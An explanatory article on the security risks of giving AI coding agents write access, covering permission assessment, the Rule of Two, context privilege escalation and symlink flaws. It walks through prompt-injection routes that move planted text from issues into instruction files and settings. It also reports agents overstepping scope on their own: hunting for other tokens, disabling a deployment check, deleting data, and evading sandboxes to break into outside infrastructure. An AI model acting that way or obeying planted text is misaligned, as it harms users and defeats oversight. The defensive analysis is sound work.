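# Security risks of giving AI systems write access to software and web infrastructure

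## What changes when an AI system can write as well as read

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act on other systems. Early AI coding assistants suggested text, and a programmer decided whether to keep it. In 2026, agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin run commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push code to shared repositories on their own, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Many developers let them do this without confirming individual steps. These abilities amount to write access, which means permission to change the state of a system by editing, deleting, executing, merging, deploying or publishing.

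In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use to people entitled to it. They noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. An AI assistant that only reads can mislead its user, and it can leak what it has read if it has a way to send data out. An agent with write access can cause all three kinds of violation.

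### One bug fix, step by step

The model in an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as "read this file" or "run this command". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One instruction from a user can set off hundreds of these rounds.

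Suppose a developer types "fix issue 123", and issue 123 is a bug report that somebody filed on the project's public page. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools, the developer's request and any instruction file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which it loads as trusted guidance. The model requests the issue's text, and the harness fetches it. After searching the code, the model requests an edit to one file and then a test run. The tests fail, so the harness adds the error log to the prompt. The model requests a second edit, and the tests pass.

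So far the change exists only on the developer's machine. The agent now saves it on a branch (a separate line of work), pushes the branch to the shared repository and opens a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the change. This proposal goes through the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated steps that test, package and release code. Someone with the authority to merge the change then adds it to the main version. In some projects the merge itself starts a release.

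According to Bolin, the Codex prompt describes the sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, are not covered and must enforce their own limits. A team that hears "the agent runs in a sandbox" may therefore assume more protection than it has.

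### The permissions in rising order

An assistant that can only suggest text does harm when a person acts on its suggestions. OWASP gives the example of a model recommending software packages that don't exist. Attackers look for these invented names, register malicious packages under them and wait for a developer to install one. The developer can still check the package before installing it.

Permission to edit files removes that pause. The new harm is an unrequested change to material people already trust, which may destroy work or go unnoticed. According to OWASP, agents routinely change tests, dependency lists and pipeline settings unrelated to the request, and reviewers looking for the requested fix miss these edits.

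Once an agent can run commands, the possible harm extends beyond the project folder to everything the developer's account can reach, including other projects, stored credentials and the network. Data can then leave through outbound network traffic, or egress. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching configuration files for other tokens, which are credentials that let anyone who holds them act on a service.

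Changes to a shared repository affect other people. Colleagues pull a bad change onto their own machines, and the pipeline automatically runs altered build scripts, often with more privileges than the developer has. A deletion is also a loss for everyone who uses the repository. The same log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and removed branches from a shared repository.

Publishing puts outsiders at risk, because they may install a package or act on a web page before anyone withdraws it. Copies remain after the original is deleted, so the organisation cannot undo a disclosure. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to share a debugging script by posting it to an outside code-sharing service, although the user might have considered the contents confidential.

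Write access to live services can cause the most immediate harm, because customers are using those services when the change is made and there may be no other copy of the data. Anthropic's log records attempts to restructure a production database, and agents elsewhere have deleted live databases.

This order ranks the harms, but a lower permission can sometimes give access to a higher one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking. An attacker who influenced one edit could therefore gain the ability to run commands. Similarly, where a merge triggers a release, permission to merge is also permission to deploy. It therefore makes sense to rank each permission by the most powerful action it can trigger.

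### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In the bug fix, the obvious place to plant it is the issue, since anyone can usually file one on a public project. OWASP warns that an agent told to fix an issue may obey instructions hidden in the issue's body. Attackers can also plant instructions in review comments, error logs, release notes and web pages.

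The weakness comes from how the model receives its input. Before each query, the harness converts the whole conversation into a single sequence of word fragments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that special markers show where the system's instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs begin, but that nothing in the model's architecture enforces these divisions. The same internal machinery processes all of the text. Developers can train a model to give more weight to text under some markers than under others, but this produces only a tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it.

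In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a carelessly written program executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

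An agent that refused every instruction found in tool output would fail at ordinary work. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks the user to confirm an action by entering a code from their inbox, an instruction the agent has to follow to finish the job. Bug reports, too, often consist of instructions for reproducing a fault.

A stricter design splits the agent in two and keeps untrusted text away from the half that holds the permissions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that the privileged half could then not even read the list of open issues. The paper instead proposes letting through only values such as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, which cannot carry a custom instruction. The amount of information from a bug report that can be passed on this way will depend on the bug.

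*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most other defences partly reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. It cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is poor evidence about current models. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that defences inside the model can cut successful attacks substantially, and object only to using them as the sole boundary. Their objection seems right, because an attacker can file many issues and needs only one to succeed.

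### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone else gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the original example. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory so it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

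The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user presumably did not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify which one a given write relied on. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises access to it. With capabilities, the compiler could write debugging output only to a file for which the user had supplied a ticket.

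An agent asked to fix issue 123 in a code repository is in the same position as the compiler in the classic confused deputy example. It has the developer's authority but acts on text from a stranger who has none. The risk is greatest when one agent can access private data, read untrusted text and send data out, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. David C argues that classical confused deputy flaws can be fixed but language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should use conventional software controls to limit what a confused model can do.

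He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent under this rule can still be useful on a public project, where a stranger can typically read the code and propose a change but cannot merge it or see the project's secrets. With only those powers, the agent could still open a pull request containing the bug fix.

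### Three causes of harm

No attacker appears in the incidents from Anthropic's log described above. A security team has to plan for three causes of harm:

- An attacker steers the agent, usually through prompt injection.
- The agent makes an honest mistake. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, for example, or somebody else's branch for its own.
- The agent goes beyond its assigned scope. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

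Honest mistakes are easy to confuse with actions that exceed an agent's scope. An honest mistake would have been acceptable if the facts had been as the agent assumed, but an agent can have every fact right and still exceed its scope because it lacks permission.

Anthropic observes that blocking a dangerous action works whatever its cause, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. Defences that act earlier each address only some causes. A filter for planted instructions won't catch an agent that confuses two databases. Clearly separating test and production systems prevents that confusion but does little against an attacker who intends to hit production. Keeping spare credentials out of the agent's reach and stating exactly what a request covers both curb overreach, but an attacker can still corrupt files the agent is allowed to edit.

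Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. It wrote in early 2026 that it did not see this in practice, but an incident that July made this cause harder to dismiss. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, OpenAI was training and evaluating agents internally with some safeguards disabled. The agents used a shared package service to communicate between separate sandboxes and to get around network restrictions. They broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

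No outside attacker directed the agents, which were pursuing their evaluation tasks at the time. Whatever their goals were, they went far beyond any scope a person had assigned. The package service was itself a confused deputy because it made outbound requests for the agents that they could not make directly.

### Threat model, blast radius and least privilege

In a threat model, a team states what it wants to protect, from whom or what, and the routes by which harm could come. For the bug fix, the team might list the main branch and the repository's secrets as things to protect, and strangers who file issues and the agent's own errors as sources of danger. The routes would include issue text, instruction files and newly installed packages. No one can prove that such a list is complete. Saltzer and Schroeder described security as a negative requirement and said that proving it would mean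 showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

An agent session's blast radius is everything it could damage or disclose if it went wrong. If an agent runs unattended with a developer's full permissions, OWASP considers its blast radius equivalent to that of a compromised developer workstation.

Write access also lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. Suppose issue 123 contains a hidden instruction to weaken a security check. If the agent can only read, the instruction stays in that session's prompt and disappears when the session ends. If the agent can edit files, it may copy the instruction into AGENTS.md. The harness then loads it as trusted guidance in the next session and, after a merge, in the sessions of every colleague who works on the project. Deleting the issue doesn't remove the copy. Christodorescu and colleagues cite a real case from 2024,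 in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that leaked the user's later conversations. A leaked secret can't be recalled either, but leaking it requires the agent to send data out, which goes beyond reading.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it primarily as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error", in a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). The rule therefore applies to an agent's mistakes as well as to attacks on the agent.

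For issue 123, the agent would be able to read the repository, edit one working copy except for the instruction files and pipeline settings, run tests without network access, and push to a single new branch. It could not merge, and it would hold no production credentials. But nobody knows at the start everything a fix will require. A fix might turn out to need a new package, for instance, and therefore network access that the developer had good reason to withhold. Christodorescu and colleagues treat adapting such limits during a task as an open research problem.

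## Assessing a permission before granting it

A request for a new permission usually describes a single addition, such as "let the agent run tests". How risky the addition is depends on what the agent can already read and change, because a small grant can complete a route from a stranger's text to a harmful action. The assessor therefore has to examine the agent as it would be after the grant. The work has five steps:

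1. List everything the agent will read, and note who can write to each source.
2. List everything the agent will be able to change.
3. Trace each path from a source that outsiders can write to, through the agent, to a harmful action.
4. For each possible change, ask whether the team could undo it and whether anything later executes or trusts the result.
5. Record who owns the permission and when it expires.

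### Filling in the lists

The list of sources should include easily forgotten ones, such as error logs that repeat user input, the output of other agents, and tools' descriptions of themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, warns that a tool can return arbitrary instructions to the model and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

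The people who give the agent its orders are also a source of risk. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a patching agent broad write access to the files on its machines. An insider with no special privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The company granted the access for installing patches, but the list of changes has to include everything the permission allows.

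When tracing paths, the assessor should assume that the agent will follow a planted instruction. A path counts as closed only if something outside the model closes it, such as a missing tool, a blocked network address or a token without the necessary permission.

Whether the team can undo a change depends on the agent's other permissions. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the agent cannot also delete the backup. How the changed content is used later is just as important. An edit to a text file may be trivial, or it may be serious because an installation script reads the file a week later.

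Giving each permission an owner and an expiry date protects against permissions that nobody reviews again. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An expiry date would have forced somebody to repeat the assessment after the other agents began to rely on the procurement agent. A new tool or data source is a reason to repeat it sooner.

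### The lethal trifecta

Tracing every path takes time, but two rules of thumb help an assessor find the worst ones quickly. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents a planted instruction from leading to theft of the data. External communication is the hardest to recognise, because data can leave through any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks.

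A single tool can expose an AI system to untrusted content, give it access to private data, and let it send that data out. Willison's example is the official MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service. The server could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed, as well as private repositories. It could also publish what it had read by creating pull requests.

Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They cannot do this for a user who combines one vendor's email tool with another vendor's web tool. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect and block these attacks, and he considers stopping 95% of them a failing grade. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

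### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses an agent that deletes a database on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) builds on Willison's idea and extends it to changes of state. Its name comes from an older rule for Google's Chromium browser. That rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, allows code to combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

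Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

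| Properties the agent keeps | Example | How the design limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive access | A public travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Untrusted input and the power to act or communicate | A research assistant that browses and fills in forms on any website | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private information |
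| Sensitive access and the power to act or communicate | An internal coding agent that changes production systems | A filter admits data according to who wrote it, and people review what it wrongly blocks |

A filter that keeps untrusted text from a coding agent would be hard to maintain, because the agent takes in such text whenever it reads the documentation of a public package or an error log containing a customer's input.

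Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. It could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate. But the web text remains in the agent's context after the switch, and it might contain a planted instruction to delete something. An assessor would therefore need to confirm that the agent cannot change those internal systems either.

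Meta says the rule addresses the most severe consequences of prompt injection but does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also says the rule fits some useful agents badly, such as background processes that no one is watching.

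### Willison's objection

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, a post of 2 November, welcomed the rule because it took changes of state into account. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe". He pointed out that this combination can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or data. Making an exception for it would correct the rule, but he thought it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

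Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" meant any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it is private. Under that definition, an agent without access to sensitive systems could write freely only to things that don't matter to the user's security, such as the contents of a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

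The reply preserves the rule but makes one of its terms harder to apply. If an agent can write only to unimportant systems, a stranger's instructions can't do much damage. But a team now has to know which systems are unimportant, and the list of permissions doesn't contain that information. A public wiki page, for example, may look unimportant even though new employees copy installation commands from it. Willison's objection therefore remains good practical advice. An assessor who finds untrusted input together with any power to change state should also ask what executes or relies on the result.

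### A triage agent gains two permissions

Suppose a public software project runs an agent on every new issue. The agent reads the issue and picks one label, such as "bug" or "duplicate", from a fixed list. The harness applies the label, so the model never handles a credential.

Anyone can file an issue, so the input is untrusted. The agent can change only labels. An attacker could get a report of a security flaw marked "duplicate", and a maintainer might then overlook the report, but correcting the label takes seconds. The assessor still has to check whether any automation acts on labels. Some projects start a build job when a certain label appears, so an agent that can apply that label can also start the job. If no automation responds to the labels on the list, the team can let the agent run unattended. In Rule of Two terms, the agent has untrusted input and can change state but has no sensitive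 access.

The maintainers next want the agent to reproduce the bugs people report, so they propose giving it a shell, a command line for running programs. Someone who files an issue could then, in effect, choose commands for the project's machine to run, and those commands could access everything the agent's account can.

The verdict depends on where the shell runs. The team could use a disposable container, an isolated environment that it creates for one issue and destroys afterwards. If the container holds only public code and has no network access, an attacker who takes it over gains very little. The team can install the packages needed for testing before the agent starts. Two details need checking:

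- The credential for applying labels must stay outside the container. Otherwise commands in the shell could use it for anything the credential permits, and the fixed list of labels would no longer restrict the agent.
- The container must share no storage with later runs or with the build pipeline. Otherwise a file planted through one issue could affect the handling of the next.

If both are in order, the team can grant shell access. If the shell instead ran on a maintainer's laptop, the team should refuse, because the agent would gain access to private files and stored credentials.

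Finally, the maintainers propose giving the agent a repository token so that it can submit fixes. Suppose they choose the token that is easiest to create, which can write to the project's code and also read the organisation's private repositories. The assessor can now identify two serious attacks, neither of which the team could fully undo. A planted instruction could make the agent copy private code into a public pull request, as in Willison's GitHub example. It could also make the agent push altered code, which the build pipeline would run and which might reach users in a release.

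The token changes the assessment because the agent would then have all three parts of the lethal trifecta and all three properties in the Rule of Two. It should not run unattended with this token. A request form that mentioned only "a token for submitting fixes" would not reveal the danger, which comes from combining the token with the untrusted issues and the shell.

A narrower permission may be enough. Following the rule that David C passed on, the team could give the agent an account that can only propose changes from its own copy of the public repository. The container would then need a network connection to the code-hosting service, an additional permission that the team should assess too. The team would also need to check that the build pipeline applies the same restrictions to the agent's proposals as to a stranger's. It could name the maintainer who asked for the change as the permission's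 owner and set the permission to expire after about three months. Even the original permission to apply labels needs a new assessment if someone later adds a build job that starts when a label appears.

### Harm without an attacker

Every factor that changed the verdict on the triage agent involved an attacker. Neither rule of thumb covers an agent that receives only trusted instructions and deletes the wrong thing, and the Rule of Two permits an agent with trusted inputs to change production systems. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists three risks particular to agents. The Rule of Two addresses only the first, which is that models may encounter adversarial data. The other two are that models may be insecure because somebody poisoned their training data, and that they may do harm without any adversarial input.

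*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often AI systems cause harm without an attacker. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, analysed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved. They count 137 incidents of real-world damage, a category that covers damaged systems, lost money and unauthorised actions in a user's name. Of those, 65 involved deleted data or destroyed code. In almost all the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or a repository and could run destructive commands without confirmation.

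The three categories of incident add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, so it is unclear whether all 137 damage cases belong to the 188 without an attacker. Cyera reports 65 deletions in the text but 69 in its chart. Either way, deletions make up about half of the damage cases.

Public reports are also a poor sample. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic incidents and probably undercounts failures that leave no trace, such as silently corrupted records. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private, and victims of an attack may stay quiet for legal reasons or never learn of it. The count of 188 out of 344 cases therefore doesn't establish that mistakes cause more harm than attacks.

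Some entries are weak in other ways. One rests on a user's bug report that Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between the user's accounts without permission while closing a single trading position. Another concerns an AI customer-service system at Sears whose records were in a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like a configuration error than an agent's action. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to clean and group the entries, then reviewed them by hand.

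The count also grew much faster from December 2025, after rising by 27 cases between January and November. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the increase to companies letting agents act unattended. Growth in the number of users or in press interest could also explain it, and nobody has a count of uneventful agent sessions, so the rate of incidents per session can't be calculated.

Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The claim that its recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases is the company's own judgement, made after the fact. Still, the dataset supports the modest conclusion that agents working on ordinary tasks delete things often enough for an assessor to check for this risk even where every input is trusted. For the triage agent,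 that means asking what the token would let it delete if it misunderstood an honest bug report.

### What official bodies and OWASP recommend

OWASP (2025) drew on incidents to write its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Four of the ten categories bear directly on a permission request, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them:

- Goal hijack: malicious content changes the agent's objective.
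- Tool misuse: ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned input lead the agent to misuse a legitimate tool.
- Identity and privilege abuse: the agent reuses, escalates or leaks credentials it has inherited.
- Supply chain vulnerabilities: the agent depends on compromised tools or prompts.

An assessor can use the categories to check that the lists are complete. The categories overlap, so sorting each risk into exactly one has little benefit. For example, OWASP files the GitHub MCP case under supply chain, although goal hijacking describes it equally well.

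According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide to the list, OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Assessing a permission therefore includes asking how independently the agent can use it. For example, a triage agent that runs only when a maintainer starts it gives an attacker fewer opportunities than one with identical permissions that runs on every new issue. Another vendor's guide, Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, recommends watching for sequences of tool calls that are each legitimate but together produce an unauthorised result. Reviewers can look for the same kind of sequence when they trace an agent's possible paths before granting a permission.

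NIST has concentrated on identity. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises five habits in early deployments, and each gives an assessor something to ask:

- Does the agent have its own identity, or does it borrow a person's credentials?
- How soon does its credential expire?
- Could the credential be narrower?
- Does the agent run under a user's local account, with everything that account can reach?
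- Does the design depend on a person approving so many requests that they stop reading them?

NIST also warns that agents with strictly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. The assessment therefore has to cover the permissions the team grants and anything else the agent can reach.

In October 2026 NIST followed this with ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. A simple way to begin is to give each permission an owner and an expiry date. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

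That same month NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before any deployment, and deploying only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied. Teams should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so a team that assessed only for control incidents would miss the attacks on the triage agent.

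*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for introducing agents in stages and continually reassessing them as threats change. In separate advice on cyber defence, the Australian agency recommends increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

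The triage agent that only applies labels easily passes the agencies' test. Meta's internal coding agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but it changes production systems, which is hard to call low-risk. A team that deploys such an agent accepts more risk than six national agencies advise, and the assessment record should name the person who accepted that risk.

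## Allowing changes to files

Permission to edit files is riskier than it sounds, because programs read many of a project's files automatically. A changed build script takes effect the next time anyone builds the project, and an edit to a harness's settings can let an agent run commands, as in the Amp case.

*GHSA 4pqh 4ggm jfmm*, a security advisory for the coding agent Roo Code, describes a similar flaw. Users could let the agent write files without asking, though this option was off by default. When it was on, an attacker who influenced the agent's prompt could make the agent write settings or tasks for the code editor, which could run those tasks when the developer next opened the project. The fix added the editor's workspace files to a list of protected files, which the agent can change only with explicit approval.

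### Sorting files by what happens to them later

To decide which files need protection, a team can ask what will read each one after the agent has changed it. Most files in a software project fall into one of four groups:

- **Ordinary source code, tests and documentation.** This code runs too, but usually only when somebody starts the program or its tests, so there is time to review it or to confine it in a sandbox.
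- **Files that execute during routine work.** Build scripts, package lists with installation steps, editor tasks and Git hooks (scripts that run when a developer commits a change) all belong here.
- **Instruction files, skills and memory files.** The harness loads these into later sessions. Memory files hold notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next.
- **The harness's own settings.** These determine which commands run without approval and which MCP servers start. Saved approvals can also contain secrets.

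A file's group depends on the tools in use as well as on the file itself. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional mode in the coding agent Aider that watches source files and treats specially marked comments as instructions. When this mode is on, any source file can act as an instruction file. Similarly, a skill for Claude Code can include a command that the harness runs when the agent uses the skill. If a file fits two groups, the team should apply the stricter rule.

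### Context privilege escalation

Markers divide a prompt into parts and give each part a role. OpenAI uses five roles, which from most to least trusted are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page or bug report that the agent fetches arrives in the tool role, the least trusted. If the agent copies that text into a file, the text loses its role. When the harness later loads the file, it assigns the text whatever role it gives files of that kind.

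Li and colleagues call the result context privilege escalation. They describe each source of context as a triple, S = (s, ρ, σ), where s is the content, ρ is the role in which it enters the prompt and σ is its scope. Scope has at least three levels. Session scope covers one run of the agent, project scope covers every session in one project, and user scope covers all of a user's projects.

Suppose an attacker controls the content of S₁ = (s₁, ρ₁, σ₁), and the same or similar content ends up in S₂ = (s₂, ρ₂, σ₂). The paper defines two forms of escalation:

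- If ρ₁ < ρ₂, the text has moved into a more trusted role. This is message-role context privilege escalation.
- If σ₁ < σ₂, the text has moved into a longer-lasting or wider scope. This is cross-scope context privilege escalation.

Both forms occur when an agent copies a hidden instruction from issue 123 into AGENTS.md. The instruction starts in the tool role with session scope. Codex would then load it in the user role with project scope. Several other harnesses, including Cline and Kimi CLI, load such files in the system role, so the stranger's text would have the highest priority available.

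To find out how common these routes are, Li and colleagues built a tool and used it to examine 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. First, a language model read each harness's source code and listed every place from which the harness might load text. The tool then put a random marker in each place, ran the harness and intercepted its requests to the model to see whether the marker arrived and in what role. It launched the harness repeatedly, sometimes from a different folder, to establish each source's scope. Finally, it paired less privileged sources with more privileged ones and tested whether an instruction could move from one to the other.

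The first stage produced 463 candidate sources, and the second confirmed that text in 282 of them reaches the model. This does not establish that all 282 are vulnerable, though the paper's introduction calls them that. The number should still concern anyone writing a list of protected files. Each harness had 23.5 confirmed sources on average. Of the 282, 183 entered the prompt in the system role, and 255 had project or user scope. Configuration files accounted for 97, more than memory and instruction files combined.

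The third stage tested 1,761 paths. In a first run, the agent encountered an instruction to write a second, harmless instruction into the more privileged source. The tool then deleted the first instruction and started the agent on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the second instruction reached the more privileged source on 1,315 paths, and the agent later obeyed it on 1,034, just under 59% of all paths tested. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed on 31 of its 51 paths.

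These figures do not measure how often an outside attacker would succeed. Some paths begin in a file that an outsider would first have to find a way to change, and a model has little reason to refuse a harmless instruction such as adding a tag to its reply. However, the tool used simple, fixed wording, and a skilled attacker could write something more persuasive, so Li and colleagues regard the confirmed paths as a lower bound. The results suggest that teams should stop planted text from being written to files, since models often obey it once the harness has loaded it from a trusted location.

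The paper sorts the weaknesses behind these paths into 16 attack vectors. Seven come from the places where harnesses look for context, which can include the names of files and folders. Two come from the plain-text tags that mark the parts of a prompt. The other seven come from the rules for loading and replacing content, and one of these is an agent's ability to edit its own configuration. Ten of the 12 agents could edit their own configuration in "YOLO" mode, which lets an agent act with little or no human approval. Claude Code and Aider still asked for permission first.

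In one demonstration, a prompt injection turned permission to edit files into permission to run commands. A project maintainer used Cline to read incoming issues. He allowed it to read and edit files but not to execute anything, and warned it about prompt injection. The model recognised the planted instructions and printed them for him, as he had asked. But Cline identified tool calls by looking for tags in the model's text, so it treated the printed passage as a request to write to an instruction file and to Cline's own settings file. The change to the settings turned on automatic approval for commands. A rule preventing Cline from writing to its own settings would have blocked that change.

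In another demonstration, Gemini CLI ran in a sandbox that confined it to a downloaded project, but its built-in memory tool could still write to the user's global memory file outside the project. An instruction file deep in the project's folders told the agent to save a note there. The note would remain after the user deleted the project, and the harness would load it in every later session on any project. A stranger's pull request can also contain this kind of instruction file.

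Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk. The researchers also ask vendors to publish a manifest of every source a harness loads, including each source's role and scope. Until vendors do, teams that want a complete list of files to protect have to compile it from the software itself.

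### GhostApproval

Protecting a path helps only if the harness checks the file it will write to. A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder, and a program that writes to the link normally changes the target. A harness that checks only the link's path can therefore change a protected file. Git repositories can contain symbolic links, so a downloaded project may include some.

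*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six coding assistants mishandled these links. Wiz's researchers built a project in which an apparently harmless settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. The project's setup notes included an instruction to add text to the settings file. If a developer told the agent to follow the notes, the agent could add the text to the sensitive file and give a stranger access to the computer. The agent would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

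The six tools gave the developer different chances to stop the write:

| Tool | What the developer saw | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request naming the link but not its target | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A request naming the link but not its target | Fixed |
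| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | No fix yet |
| Augment | No request at all | No fix yet |

According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), there was no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

In the Claude Code test, the model correctly identified the target in its reasoning as a configuration file for the command line, but the permission prompt showed only the harmless name. Anthropic told Wiz that this "falls outside our current threat model". It argued that the user confirms trust in a folder before the session starts and then approves the particular edit, so both decisions belong to the user. Wiz replied that a person who sees the wrong file name can't give meaningful consent. It also pointed out that Amazon, Google and Cursor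 had treated the same behaviour as a vulnerability.

The two companies' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. Anthropic says a warning about links shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 show the warning. The early warning may not have covered every case, but neither company says so.

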